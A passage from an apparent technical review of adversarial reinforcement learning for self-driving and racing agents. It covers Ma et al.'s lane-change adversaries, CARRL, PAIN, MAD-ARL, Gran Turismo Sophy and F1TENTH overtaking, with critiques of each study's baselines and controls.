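Ma and colleagues adapted the method to driving. They trained the players in turn, each learning a best response to the other's average policy. But averaging is harder when actions are continuous. In the two-lane game, the correct average of going left and going right is to choose each with equal probability. A network that averaged the steering angles would steer the car straight at whatever divides the lanes.

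Their average networks output a bell curve, which has only one peak. If an adversary's past policies pushed the steering 4° left half the time and 4° right the other half, the best-fitting bell curve would be centred on zero, and about two-thirds of its disturbances would be weaker than the originals. The average adversary may therefore have been weaker than the policies it averaged, which could account for some of the method's advantage.

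### Which drivers were safer

Ma and colleagues trained five networks. The baseline learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with no disturbances. The other four each paired one of two training methods, alternating training or fictitious self-play, with one of the adversary's two rewards. They ran each network 500 times in each test and measured the average reward, excluding the penalty for leaving the road, and the share of drives that ended off the road.

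| Test | What changed | Fictitious self-play with the bonus | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | Disturbances increasingly concentrated near the limit | No failures, and the highest reward under the harshest disturbances | Nearly as safe, but reward fell faster |
| New adversary | An adversary trained against the finished policy | No failures, reward of about 400 | Safe at first, then dropped rapidly as the adversary improved |
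| Slower steering | Steering could change by at most 4.5° per step | Safer, with slightly less reward | Higher reward |
| Different axle positions | Distance from centre of mass to axles between 0.5 and 2.5 m | Safer, with slightly less reward | Higher reward |

The last two tests, which also added random disturbances, came closest to Pinto and colleagues' original aim because they changed the car itself. The steering limit imitated a test vehicle whose wheels did not follow commands perfectly, but the policies never drove that vehicle.

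Across the tests, most of the adversarially trained policies were worse than the baseline on both safety and reward. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus was consistently safer, though it earned slightly less reward. Fictitious self-play with the zero-sum reward did poorly. Alternating training did poorly with either reward, although the bonus lowered its failure rate against a new adversary. Ma and colleagues conclude that both fictitious self-play and the bonus were needed, and suggest that the other methods converged to poor equilibria.

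The evidence for this is weak. Ma and colleagues describe one network per method, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task because results vary between runs. With only one network each, the best of the four methods may have come first partly by luck. Ma and colleagues also chose the size of the bonus by trying several values and keeping the one that worked best. Even the perfect safety record of 500 drives without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

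The comparison with the baseline has two further problems. First, Ma and colleagues matched the training time but not the amount of driving data. All the adversarially trained egos started from a baseline with 5,000 iterations of training. The baseline then continued for 10,000 iterations with batches of 4,000, while the others made 20,000 updates with batches of 400, so its further training used five times as much data as each of theirs. That alone could explain why most of them drove worse. Second, the baseline was trained without disturbances, so the experiment can't show whether a learned adversary was better than random noise, which takes much less computation.

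In the test with a new adversary, Ma and colleagues used the best-response network from fictitious self-play, not the average one. A best response can be easy to exploit, as "always left" is in the two-lane game. This network may have held up because it had trained against an average of many past adversaries, or because no disturbance of 4° can force a competent driver off an empty road. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

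### Three explanations for the zero-sum failures

Ma and colleagues observed three failures in zero-sum training. The ego could become too cautious to drive well. It could also fail early in training and stay stuck with a poor policy. Finally, the adversary could push at full strength all the time, so the ego learned to handle only that disturbance and did badly against others.

Excessive caution doesn't explain the test results well. A cautious driver should earn less reward but drive more safely, and most of the adversarially trained policies earned less reward and drove less safely. The task also gives a driver few chances to show caution, because the road is empty and there are no other cars to yield to or merge between.

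Early collapse fits better, since an ego that never learned to recover would score badly on both measures. In their conclusions, Ma and colleagues also suggest that the adversary became too strong for the ego. But the egos had already had some training when the adversary was introduced. The fully trained baseline also stayed on the road in nearly all drives with random disturbances close to the limit, so a trained ego can handle random disturbances of that size. A learned adversary is more dangerous than noise of the same strength, though, because it can time its pushes. Training curves would show whether the egos collapsed, but Ma and colleagues plot only tests of the finished policies.

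If the third explanation is right, an ego that had practised only against full-strength pushes should do relatively well against random disturbances that cluster near the limit. In the random-disturbance test, however, the policies trained with the zero-sum reward did worse than those trained with the bonus. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because the adversary may also have repeated the same sequence of left and right pushes, and learning that sequence would not help the ego against random ones.

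*Taming the Adversary* (2026), which studies other control tasks, supports the worry about overly strong adversaries. It reports that unregulated adversaries can produce disturbances so large that they dominate training. To prevent this, it uses a reward based on the ratio of the ego's cost to the size of the disturbance. An adversary then gains little from a larger disturbance unless the damage grows in proportion, and the designer has no bonus to tune. The benefit appeared largest where an unregulated adversary was most destabilising. The resulting policies also coped with changes in mass that were absent from training, though not equally well on every task.

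### Attacks only at critical moments

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, have two objections to the usual design, the first of which concerns the zero-sum reward. A driving reward covers speed and comfort as well as safety, so an adversary that earns its negative can gain from harm unrelated to safety. Under the Stanford reward, for example, moving the car from 4 to 6 cm off the centre line cuts the position reward from 3 points to 0.98. A zero-sum adversary would gain about 2 points per step from a shift that a passenger would hardly notice.

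They also object to adversaries that act at every step, because danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments and an ego under constant attack never learns what normal driving looks like.

Wei and colleagues' own method, CARRL, addresses both. The ego must turn left across traffic at a junction, and it controls only its acceleration. Its reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides. With a zero-sum reward, the adversary could gain almost as much from making the ego stand still for one step as from the collision penalty. Wei and colleagues therefore give the adversary 1 point for a collision and nothing for anything else, which makes the game general-sum. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already used this reward, but its adversary could attack any number of times. In CARRL, the adversary can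 attack in at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode.

The attack falsifies what the ego observes but does not change its controls. At each step, the adversary chooses whether to attack and sets a target acceleration for the ego. A search procedure then looks for a small change to the observed speeds, distances and directions that would move the ego's chosen acceleration towards the target. The search needs access to the ego's network, so the attack assumes a very well-informed attacker.

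At most a sixth of the steps in an episode are under attack, so the ego has few examples of attacks to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore keep attacked and normal steps in separate memories and draw half of each training batch from each. They also penalise the ego if its choices under attack differ too much from those it would make with the true observation.

The researchers compared CARRL with six other methods. The table gives collision rates for CARRL and two of the six, SAC-Lag and DARRL. SAC-Lag, which learns under a safety constraint but without an adversary, had the lowest collision rate of the six in every attack test. DARRL trains against continuous attacks.

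| Limit on the change to each observed value | CARRL | SAC-Lag | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.67% | 18.33% |
| 0.03 | 3.67% | 31.83% | 51.83% |
| 0.05 | 4.40% | 50.50% | 57.83% |
| 0.07 | 38.67% | 61.33% | 65.17% |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%. That figure is the gap in percentage points at the strongest attack. The relative reduction is 37% there and much larger for the weaker attacks. CARRL's protection also weakens fairly abruptly, as raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.07 increased its collision rate almost ninefold.

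A comparison by Wei and colleagues directly tests the objection to continuous attacks. They trained a version of CARRL whose adversary could attack at every step, and it did worse than standard CARRL both in normal traffic and under sparse attacks. Under continuous attack, standard CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than this version but 6.5% fewer successful turns. If both figures are percentage points, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for standard CARRL, which suggests that its car often waited at the junction until time ran out.

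The experiment does not directly test the objection to zero-sum rewards, because Wei and colleagues did not train a version of CARRL with a zero-sum adversary. The gains could instead come from the sparse attacks, the separate memories or the penalty for inconsistent choices. CARRL had also practised against the kind of attack used in the main tests, while the other methods had not.

CARRL also drives more slowly. Without attacks, it averaged 10.98 m/s, compared with 12.97 m/s for PPO, a standard method that also completed every turn without a collision. Wei and colleagues accept the lower speed as a consequence of caution. But a slower car has more time to correct a bad decision, and they did not test the other methods at CARRL's speed.

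The results for the other methods also vary a lot between studies. Fan and colleagues tested DARRL on the same kind of left turn, with the same speed limit and traffic density. Without attacks, it collided in 1.5% of their runs, compared with 18.33% in the CARRL experiments. Part of CARRL's lead over DARRL may therefore be due to poor training of DARRL in the CARRL experiments.

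## One car rewarded for reaching its goal, another for hitting it

The adversaries in the lane-change and left-turn experiments interfered with the ego's own controls or observations. Another road user can only endanger the ego by driving badly near it. Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, therefore put the adversary in its own car and rewarded it for crashing into the ego. They ran the experiment in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. Their system, PAIN, keeps the basic idea of robust adversarial reinforcement learning but replaces the disturbing force with a second driver.

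### Two cars with the same eyes and pedals

The ego has to drive a 1.4 km route. The adversary starts some distance ahead, facing the ego. Both cars have the same inputs and actions.

Each car has one forward camera with a 110° field of view, so neither can see what is behind it. CARLA labels every pixel by the kind of object it shows. Gupta and colleagues remove the vegetation and road markings, convert the rest to a small greyscale image, and give the network the last four images so that it can infer movement. The network also receives the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, along with its previous throttle, steering and brake commands. The experiment does not include traffic laws.

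A car has nine actions. It can accelerate, slow down or hold its pedals steady, while steering left, steering right or holding the wheel steady. An action changes the previous command by a fixed step of 0.2. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so going from straight ahead to full lock takes five steps.

The two reward functions share several terms:

| Term | Ego | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gains for speed along the lane, loses for sideways speed and for nearly stopping | Gains for speed along the lane, loses for sideways speed |
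| Destination | Gains for being near the goal, with a bonus for arriving | The same, but its goal is the ego's starting point |
| Collision | Loses for any collision | Gains for hitting the ego, loses for hitting anything else |
| Distance between the cars | No effect | Gains for being close to the ego |
| Distance from the planned route | Loses more the further it strays | The same, but only beyond a set distance |
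| Steering | Loses for steering hard | Loses for steering hard |
| Acceleration | Loses above a comfort limit | No effect |

The game is general-sum because the adversary gains nothing when the ego drives slowly or uncomfortably, and both cars can score well as they approach each other at speed. The adversary's stated aim is to hit the ego as hard as possible, but the collision bonus is the same for a scrape as for a head-on crash, so only the speed term rewards a harder impact.

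The adversary's reward terms for its destination, planned route and steering have little to do with hitting the ego. They are shaping terms, extra rewards that guide learning towards a preferred kind of behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found that without them, the adversary learned to drive in circles at top speed and block the road. It probably did so because circling was an easy way to collect the collision bonus, as the ego had to pass that point to finish its route. The speed term is unlikely to be the reason, because a circling car drives against the lane direction as much as along it.

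This policy was good by the adversary's reward, and Gupta and colleagues expected it to have a high hit rate. They rejected it because the ego would have met the same obstacle in every episode. The shaping terms therefore probably make the adversary worse at hitting the ego but give the ego more varied practice.

### Two meanings of "dueling"

Gupta and colleagues train both cars with a "dueling double deep Q-network". "Dueling" describes the structure of a single network, not the contest between the cars. PAIN's baseline, the ego car trained without an adversary, also used a dueling network.

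A deep Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and drives as well as it can afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. A double deep Q-network uses one copy of the network to pick the best next action and another to score it, which reduces the tendency to overestimate Q.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last layers of such a network into two streams. One estimates V(s), how good the situation is overall. The other estimates A(s, a), how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. The network combines them as

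$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Suppose V is 20 and the advantage stream gives 3 for braking, 0 for holding steady and −6 for accelerating. The mean advantage is −1, so the three Q-values are 24, 21 and 15, and the car brakes. Without subtracting the mean, the split would be arbitrary, because adding 10 to V and taking 10 off every advantage would leave all the Q-values unchanged.

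The design suits driving because the choice of action often hardly matters. On a clear road, the network can learn that the situation is good without learning this separately for each of the nine actions. Wang and colleagues showed that in the Atari racing game Enduro, the value stream responded to the road and to the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage stream responded strongly to the image only when a car was directly ahead. In a simple maze with 5 actions, the dueling network learned no faster than an ordinary one, but it did better with 10 and 20 actions.

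The contest between the two cars comes from their rewards, and it would exist with any learning algorithm.

### Training order and results

Gupta and colleagues first trained the ego alone on the empty route until it could drive safely. To speed this up, they used a simple path-following controller to choose some of the exploratory actions early in training. This solo-trained ego was the baseline. They then copied its network into both cars, so the adversary also began as a competent driver, and trained the pair together. They tested two versions of the ego, Model 1 after 243,000 episodes and Model 2 after 353,000.

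Each test consisted of 100 trials. On the empty route, all three egos finished every trial with similar average rewards, so training against the adversary had not hurt performance on the original task. The other tests added either 50 cars driven by CARLA's autopilot, of which the ego might meet 5 to 15, or five parked cars on the ego's usual path.

| Share of trials that got this far | Baseline | Model 1 | Model 2 |
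|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cars: 25% of the route | 73% | 86% | 90% |
| Moving cars: 50% | 58% | 77% | 87% |
| Moving cars: 75% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Moving cars: 95% | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| Parked cars: 25% of the route | 61% | 79% | 89% |
| Parked cars: 50% | 20% | 37% | 59% |
| Parked cars: 75% | 7% | 22% | 35% |
| Parked cars: 95% | 4% | 12% | 22% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The average intensity of Model 2's collisions was also lower than the baseline's, by 65.5% among moving cars and 27.9% among parked ones. But Model 2 still failed to reach the 95% mark in 39 of 100 trials in ordinary traffic. Some of these failures were rear-end collisions, which an ego car with only a forward camera could not have detected in advance.

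Model 2 doesn't seem to have avoided crashes simply by driving slowly. Among moving cars, it travelled 41.8% further than the baseline on average and lasted 44.9% longer, so its overall speed was only about 2% lower. Among parked cars, it drove slightly faster than the baseline.

### Why the adversary hit the trained egos more often

In the final test, a trained adversary hit the baseline ego in 22% of trials, Model 1 in 34% and Model 2 in 28%. Models 1 and 2, which had trained against an adversary, therefore did no better than the baseline, which had trained without other cars.

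Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that the adversary trained against the ego and so became better at hitting it in particular. They add that the adversary kept improving as training went on. If all three egos faced the same finished adversary, specialisation could explain why it hit some more often than others, but general improvement can't. An adversary trained against a car that dodges may have learned where such a car goes, and may misjudge one that drives straight on.

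The figures are also uncertain. With 100 trials per ego, a gap like 22% against 28% often arises by chance, and 22% against 34% is borderline. A large improvement is unlikely, though, because 28 hits against 22 would be very surprising if Model 2 had halved the baseline's risk of being hit.

The explanation could be tested directly by freezing each ego and training a new adversary against it, as Ma and colleagues did in the lane-change experiment. If specialisation is the reason, an adversary trained against the baseline should hit it in far more than 22% of trials. If the rate stayed at 22%, the baseline would be harder to hit than the egos trained to avoid being hit, and something would have gone wrong in those egos' training.

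Gupta and colleagues also argue that the hit rate matters little in practice, because real drivers rarely try to crash into anyone. That is reasonable if the purpose is safer driving in ordinary traffic. But then the case for training against an adversary depends entirely on the results with moving and parked cars, where the comparison has a serious gap.

### The missing control

The baseline trained on an empty road, so before the tests it had never seen another car through its camera or lost reward for hitting one. The other egos trained with a hostile car. Their advantage may come from that car's hostility or from having trained with another car at all.

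Training another ego in ordinary traffic would separate these explanations. It would start from the same copied baseline and train for as many episodes as Model 2, but the other car would run on CARLA's autopilot and get no reward for crashing. If this ego also reached the 95% mark in about 61% of trials among moving cars, the adversary would have helped no more than an ordinary car. If it stayed near 23%, the adversary's behaviour would explain the improvement.

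The autopilot car would also drive in different places from the adversary, and might seldom come close to the ego. A stricter version would start it in the adversary's position, facing the ego, and send it to the ego's starting point with no reward for closeness or collision. The two cars would then meet regularly without either seeking a crash.

Matching the number of episodes also matters. Model 2 did better than Model 1 at every checkpoint in both traffic tests, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that PAIN keeps improving with longer training. But the same trend could appear with a harmless car, since the ego would also get more practice at passing it.

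### Retraining two cars at a junction

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) also uses CARLA, but with two egos and one adversary at a T-junction. Its system, MAD-ARL, works in three stages. First, the two egos learn to cross the junction together, without an adversary. The adversary then trains against one of them while that ego's network stays fixed. Finally, the adversary's network is fixed, and both egos resume training with it on the road.

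They repeated the last two stages with two different rewards for the adversary. Both rewarded progress and speed. The "collision" reward added 5 points for hitting a car or an object and 0.05 for steering off the road or out of its lane. The "off-road" reward left out the 5 points. The remaining 0.05 was apparently for the adversary's own bad steering, and nothing in the reward depended on what happened to the egos, so the off-road car was just an erratic driver.

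The erratic driver caused more trouble. The table gives averages over 50 test episodes, with ego 1 before the slash and ego 2 after it. The percentages are error rates within an episode, so a long collision counts for more than a brief one.

| Adversary present in the test | Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Collisions with cars | 19.5% / 9.6% | 25.6% / 39.3% |
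| Collision | Steering off course | 16.5% / 37.7% | 4.3% / 21.1% |
| Collision | Time to first collision | 59.7 s / 28.0 s | 92.1 s / 113.5 s |
| Off-road | Collisions with cars | 54.8% / 40.5% | 8.3% / 7.0% |
| Off-road | Steering off course | 90.7% / 97.5% | 3.6% / 16.9% |
| Off-road | Time to first collision | 13.8 s / 14.5 s | 15.2 s / 14.2 s |

Sharif and Marijan conclude that the off-road adversary is the better training partner. Retraining with it cut the egos' collision rates with cars by more than four-fifths, while retraining with the collision adversary raised them. They suggest that an ego cannot learn much from a car that crashes into it on purpose, because most of those crashes leave the ego no chance to recover. Mei and colleagues raise the same objection to unsolvable attacks.

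The collision adversary was more useful, though, for delaying the first collision. Egos retrained with it went much longer before hitting anything, about four times as long for ego 2. Those retrained with the off-road adversary crashed about as early as before but then, according to Sharif and Marijan, recovered and drove on safely. A quick recovery lowers the collision rate in a simulator, but avoiding the first crash matters more to a passenger.

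MAD-ARL provides part of the control that PAIN lacks. Its ego cars had trained together from the start and never collided with each other in the baseline test, so they could already share a junction. Unfamiliarity with other cars in general therefore can't explain their failures against the adversary.

But the retrained egos also had 133,888 more training steps than the baseline, an increase of about 45%, and no comparison pair trained for those extra steps in ordinary traffic. Those steps alone may account for some of the gain. With no adversary present, the baseline egos steered off course at rates of 9.3% and 28.3%. After retraining with either adversary, both egos had lower rates even with the adversary on the road, which suggests the baseline had not finished learning to steer. Sharif and Marijan also did not test the retrained egos without an adversary, so their results don't show whether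 the egos became safer in normal driving.

### A highway defence with ordinary traffic in training

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) comes closer to the control on the training side. It uses a simple highway simulator in which a car can only change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The first ego car learns among rule-based cars, which set their speed from the gap to the car in front and change lane when that is safe and the gain for themselves and their neighbours is large enough.

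An adversary then trains against this ego. It receives 1 point if only the ego crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash and −1 if only the adversary crashes. This makes the adversary somewhat careful about its own safety, but a manoeuvre that is certain to crash it still has a positive expected reward if the chance of the ego crashing too is above two-thirds. In the last stage, another ego learns to drive among the trained adversaries.

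Srinivasan and colleagues revised the ego's reward several times. With a high reward for speed, the car accelerated until it crashed. With a lower one, it survived longer but changed lanes constantly, until they added a small reward for staying in the right-hand lane. In the final version, the ego can earn up to 0.8 points per step and loses 1 point for a collision. Because that penalty is small, the main deterrent is probably that a crash ends the run, so the ego can't earn any more reward.

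Over 100 simulated runs among adversaries, the ego trained with adversaries earned more reward and lasted longer on average than the ego trained among rule-based cars. Srinivasan and colleagues show these averages only in a chart. They also list among their contributions an attack on a policy for several cooperating driving agents, but they report no separate result for it and leave the training of adversaries in multi-agent settings to future work.

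The baseline trained in ordinary traffic, but the reported test took place among adversaries, where only the defended ego had trained. The defended ego should do better there even if the defence made it worse at everything else. PAIN tests in ordinary traffic but lacks a baseline ego that trained there.

### Comparisons that include ordinary traffic

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a self-driving car, the ego, against attacks built from recorded traffic. It takes 500 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and changes the path of one vehicle in each so that it would endanger the ego. The method favours paths that a real driver could plausibly take and that cross the places where the ego has recently driven in that scene, so the attacks change as the ego does. On scenes held back for testing, training with these attacks made the ego safer in both unaltered and altered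 traffic.

In the ADV-0 experiments, training against the adversary lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 5 percentage points compared with training on unaltered recordings. An adversary can therefore improve ordinary driving more than training among ordinary cars does. This gain is much smaller than the 38-point difference between PAIN's baseline and Model 2. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but the contrast makes it more plausible that much of PAIN's gain came from training with another car, adversarial or not.

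Such a comparison also has to report speed. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* tested agents on ordinary recorded traffic. Those trained against a rule-based adversary had a collision rate of 13%, compared with 18% for those trained with CAT. But the agents with fewer collisions also drove about 17% slower and completed 63% of the route rather than 67%, so some of their safety may have come from caution.

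## Racing agents trained against opponents

Gupta and colleagues rewarded their ego car for reaching its goal, whether or not another car arrived first. In a race, the order of arrival decides the result, so the other cars matter even when no car is about to crash.

Driving the fastest lap and winning a race are different objectives. A driver going for the fastest lap looks for the quickest line around an empty track. To win a race, a driver only has to finish ahead, which can mean leaving the quickest line to pass, or giving up time to hold a rival back, as the leader does in Liniger and Lygeros's blocking game. Suppose a car that can lap in 114.0 seconds catches a rival that laps in 114.2. Staying behind slows it by less than 0.2%. If its reward is the distance it covers, even a slight risk of crashing can outweigh the gain from passing, so the car stays behind and finishes second with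 almost the maximum reward.

### Fast laps and a lost match

On 2 July 2021, Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, beat three leading players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. At the same event, a team of four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best players and lost by 86 points to 70. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the agent and what they changed before it won a rematch.

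Ten times a second, Sophy sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake. It receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of track and the exact position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind. Wurman and colleagues trained it on three tracks, each with its own type of car. Rewarded for progress and penalized for leaving the track, hitting walls and sliding, it was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two. After at least nine more days, its average lap on the Lago Maggiore track was about as fast as the best human lap on record.

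In traffic, that reward was not enough. If the car ahead was fast, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress points without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing term:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

Here dᵢ is how far opponent i is ahead of the agent, in metres along the centre line, and dᵢ′ is the same distance one step later. Both are negative when the opponent is behind. The sum covers only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. An agent that goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 5 metres in front gains 15 points, before weighting, and loses them if the rival gets back to 10 metres ahead. The agent therefore can't collect points by repeatedly trading places.

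When two Sophy cars are within 20 metres of each other, this reward term is zero-sum, because one car gains a metre whenever the other loses one. The whole game is general-sum, because both cars earn points for progress and lose points when they touch.

The remaining terms are as follows. A hand-tuned weight, different for each track, multiplies each one.

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
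| Progress | Gains for each metre along the track, but nothing while off course |
| Off course | Loses for time off course, more at higher speed |
| Wall | Loses for time in contact with a wall, more at higher speed |
| Tyre slip | Loses when the tyres slide away from the direction they point in (not used at Sarthe) |
| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
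| Rear-end collision | Loses for hitting a car in front, in proportion to the square of the speed difference |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault (Sarthe only) |

No reward term depends on finishing position, and discounting gives distant rewards little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9896 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one minute away for about 0.2%. A race at Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit, lasts more than 20 minutes. The reward therefore favours gaining ground over the next several seconds, an objective that is closer to winning than setting a fast lap is, though not identical to it.

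This may explain some of the weaknesses that Wurman and colleagues saw in Sophy's strategy. Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even when that leaves the rival enough room to pass back before the corner. It also tries to pass a car that is about to serve a penalty, whereas an experienced human would wait for the car to slow down.

### Why etiquette was hard to write as a reward

Racing cars touch fairly often, and the rules tolerate small accidental contact. Human judges, called stewards, review each incident and decide whether to penalise anyone based on the context, including what the contact did to the cars involved. A penalised car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones.

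Sophy can detect from the game that two cars have touched, but not who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried several rules that analysed each collision and penalised the agent according to the situation. As the researchers tried to model blame more accurately, the agents became much too aggressive, according to stewards and test drivers.

They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that when a rule excuses some collisions, the agent isn't penalized for them and can learn to exploit them. Suppose a rule blames a car that turns into another car alongside it. An agent could then push its nose inside the rival at every corner and let the rival turn into it. Under the rule, the agent would be blameless each time, but a steward who saw this happen ten times would hold it at least partly responsible.

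For the final races, Wurman and colleagues chose a cruder rule that penalised every collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for those that stewards would probably punish. The drawback is that Sophy loses points even when another car hits it from behind. At Sarthe, where speeds are highest, raising the penalty for any contact made Sophy very timid, so they added a penalty for unsporting collisions. It applies if Sophy rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or touches one in a bend, unless the other car hit it from behind.

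Training Sophy produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in speed and sportsmanship. Wurman and colleagues filtered them by lap time and collisions, ran tournaments between the best, and had test drivers race the finalists. A committee then chose which policies to enter. Sophy's sportsmanship therefore came partly from the reward and partly from people rejecting policies that scored well on it but drove badly.

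### Opponents that brake too early

Training Sophy only against copies of itself did not prepare it to race against people. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has followed only copies of itself hasn't learned to allow for this, so it hits the human from behind and gets a penalty. An opponent's mistake can therefore get a driver penalized in racing, whereas it would help a player in Go or chess.

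Wurman and colleagues trained Sophy against a mix of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained against the built-in drivers alone, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents.

An agent needs particular kinds of opponent to practise some skills. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then uses the extra speed to overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human who keeps left can stop it. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem.

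Their solution resembles the scripted cut-ins described at the start of the report. A retired competitive player identified the situations likely to decide a race on each track, and the researchers started many training runs from random variations of them. Simple controllers drove some opponents along set paths, such as the left side of the straight. Other runs placed Sophy alone on the track or among up to seven rivals. Each scenario made up a fixed share of every training batch, because Sophy tended to lose skills between rounds of training when the sampling was purely random.

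### The rematch and later versions

For the rematch on 21 October 2021, Wurman and colleagues enlarged the network, improved the training scenarios and the group of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. Each update used the next seven rewards instead of five. At Sarthe, where eight cars start from a standstill just before a tight chicane, Sophy used a policy chosen for its good starts and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

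Sophy's team won 104–52. Its cars took the first two places in all three races, and one won at Sarthe after a collision with a human at the start had dropped it to last. However, the stewards at Sarthe gave the agent two penalties for excessive contact, compared with one penalty and two warnings for the humans.

The score overstates how well Sophy raced in traffic. Places earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and Sarthe counted double. Sophy's cars started first, third, fifth and seventh, so they would have won 88–68 if no car had changed places. Of the 52-point margin, 20 points came from the starting order, which depended on qualifying times, and 32 came from places gained during the races.

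Because so much changed at once, it's impossible to tell from the two matches which change mattered. In separate tests, though, teams of Sophy cars scored lower when Wurman and colleagues removed the passing reward or the slipstream scenarios from training. The agent had advantages over people, including exact knowledge of the cars behind it and a reaction time of about 25 milliseconds, compared with 200 or more for a professional athlete. It still set superhuman lap times when Wurman and colleagues added a delay of 250 milliseconds, but they tested this only on an empty track.

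Sophy has since become a product. Sony AI added version 2.1 to the custom races in Gran Turismo 7 on 27 March 2025 (Sony AI, 2025). Version 3.0 followed in December, in an add-on listed at $29.99 in PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*. Motor1's *Gran Turismo 7 Is Getting One of Its Biggest Updates Ever* (2025) reported that the new version was exclusive to the add-on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes Sophy as a specialist policy because the game still supplies the tracks, vehicles, physics and rules.

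Researchers have also tried to remove Sophy's dependence on exact positions. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) treated Sophy's lap times as the upper limit for an image-based agent. Lee, Seno and colleagues extended the image-based approach to races with opponents in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025). When racing, their agent receives only its own camera view and onboard sensor readings, but the network that evaluates its actions during training also receives exact positions. The agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers.

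### Model cars that practised overtaking

*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent trained on empty tracks with one trained behind four other cars. It used F1TENTH cars, which are about a tenth of the size of a racing car. The four cars ran Follow the Gap, a fixed rule that steers towards the widest opening. The agent behind them could drive at 2 m/s and they could drive at only 1.5 m/s, so it had plenty of chances to pass. Sophy's developers never raced it against an otherwise identical agent that had trained alone.

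Both agents observed only their own speed, their steering angle and ten distances measured by a laser scanner. The reward was progress along the track, reduced for sharp steering changes and for coming within about half a metre of a wall or car. A collision subtracted 25 points and ended the run.

The agent trained with other cars overtook in 88% of 300 attempts in simulation, compared with 55% for the agent trained alone, on a track new to both. No run reached the time limit, so every failure was a crash. On a real track, the success rates were 87% and 56%. The agent trained with other cars could also pass cars running either of the learned policies, although it had trained only against cars running Follow the Gap.

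In the real-world tests, Steiner and colleagues limited the cars being passed to 0.75 m/s, half the ego car's top speed, and none of them tried to block. The results are therefore more about passing slower traffic than racing an equal. Lap speed and overtaking again proved to be different skills. Follow the Gap had faster average laps than either learned agent, but it completed only 44% of its overtakes.

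This was still single-objective training, so the improvement from 56% to 87% did not require an adversary. This fits the suspicion that much of PAIN's gain came simply from training with another car, adversarial or not.

Steiner and colleagues first tried a bonus for overtaking, but dropped it because it made the car drive badly whenever no opponent was directly ahead. Sophy did benefit from its passing reward, perhaps because part of every training batch came from driving alone.

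### Dense and sparse rewards for racing drones

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, separated the effect of opponents from the effect of the reward. They trained small racing drones alone or in pairs, with a dense or a sparse reward, in all four combinations. A dense reward gives feedback at every step, here for progress towards the next gate, while a sparse reward comes only with certain events.

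The sparse reward gives a drone 10 points for passing a gate while it leads and 5 for passing one while it is behind. The first drone to complete a lap gets another 50. A drone loses 0.1 points for each step of contact, 2 points for a crash that ends its flight, and a small amount for rotating fast. On a course with six gates, a drone that leads for the whole lap earns 110 points and the drone behind it earns 30, before penalties. The game is general-sum because the follower still earns points at every gate.

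The drones that trained alone flew three-lap runs with no opponent. The table gives the share of runs they completed and their average lap times.

| Course | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
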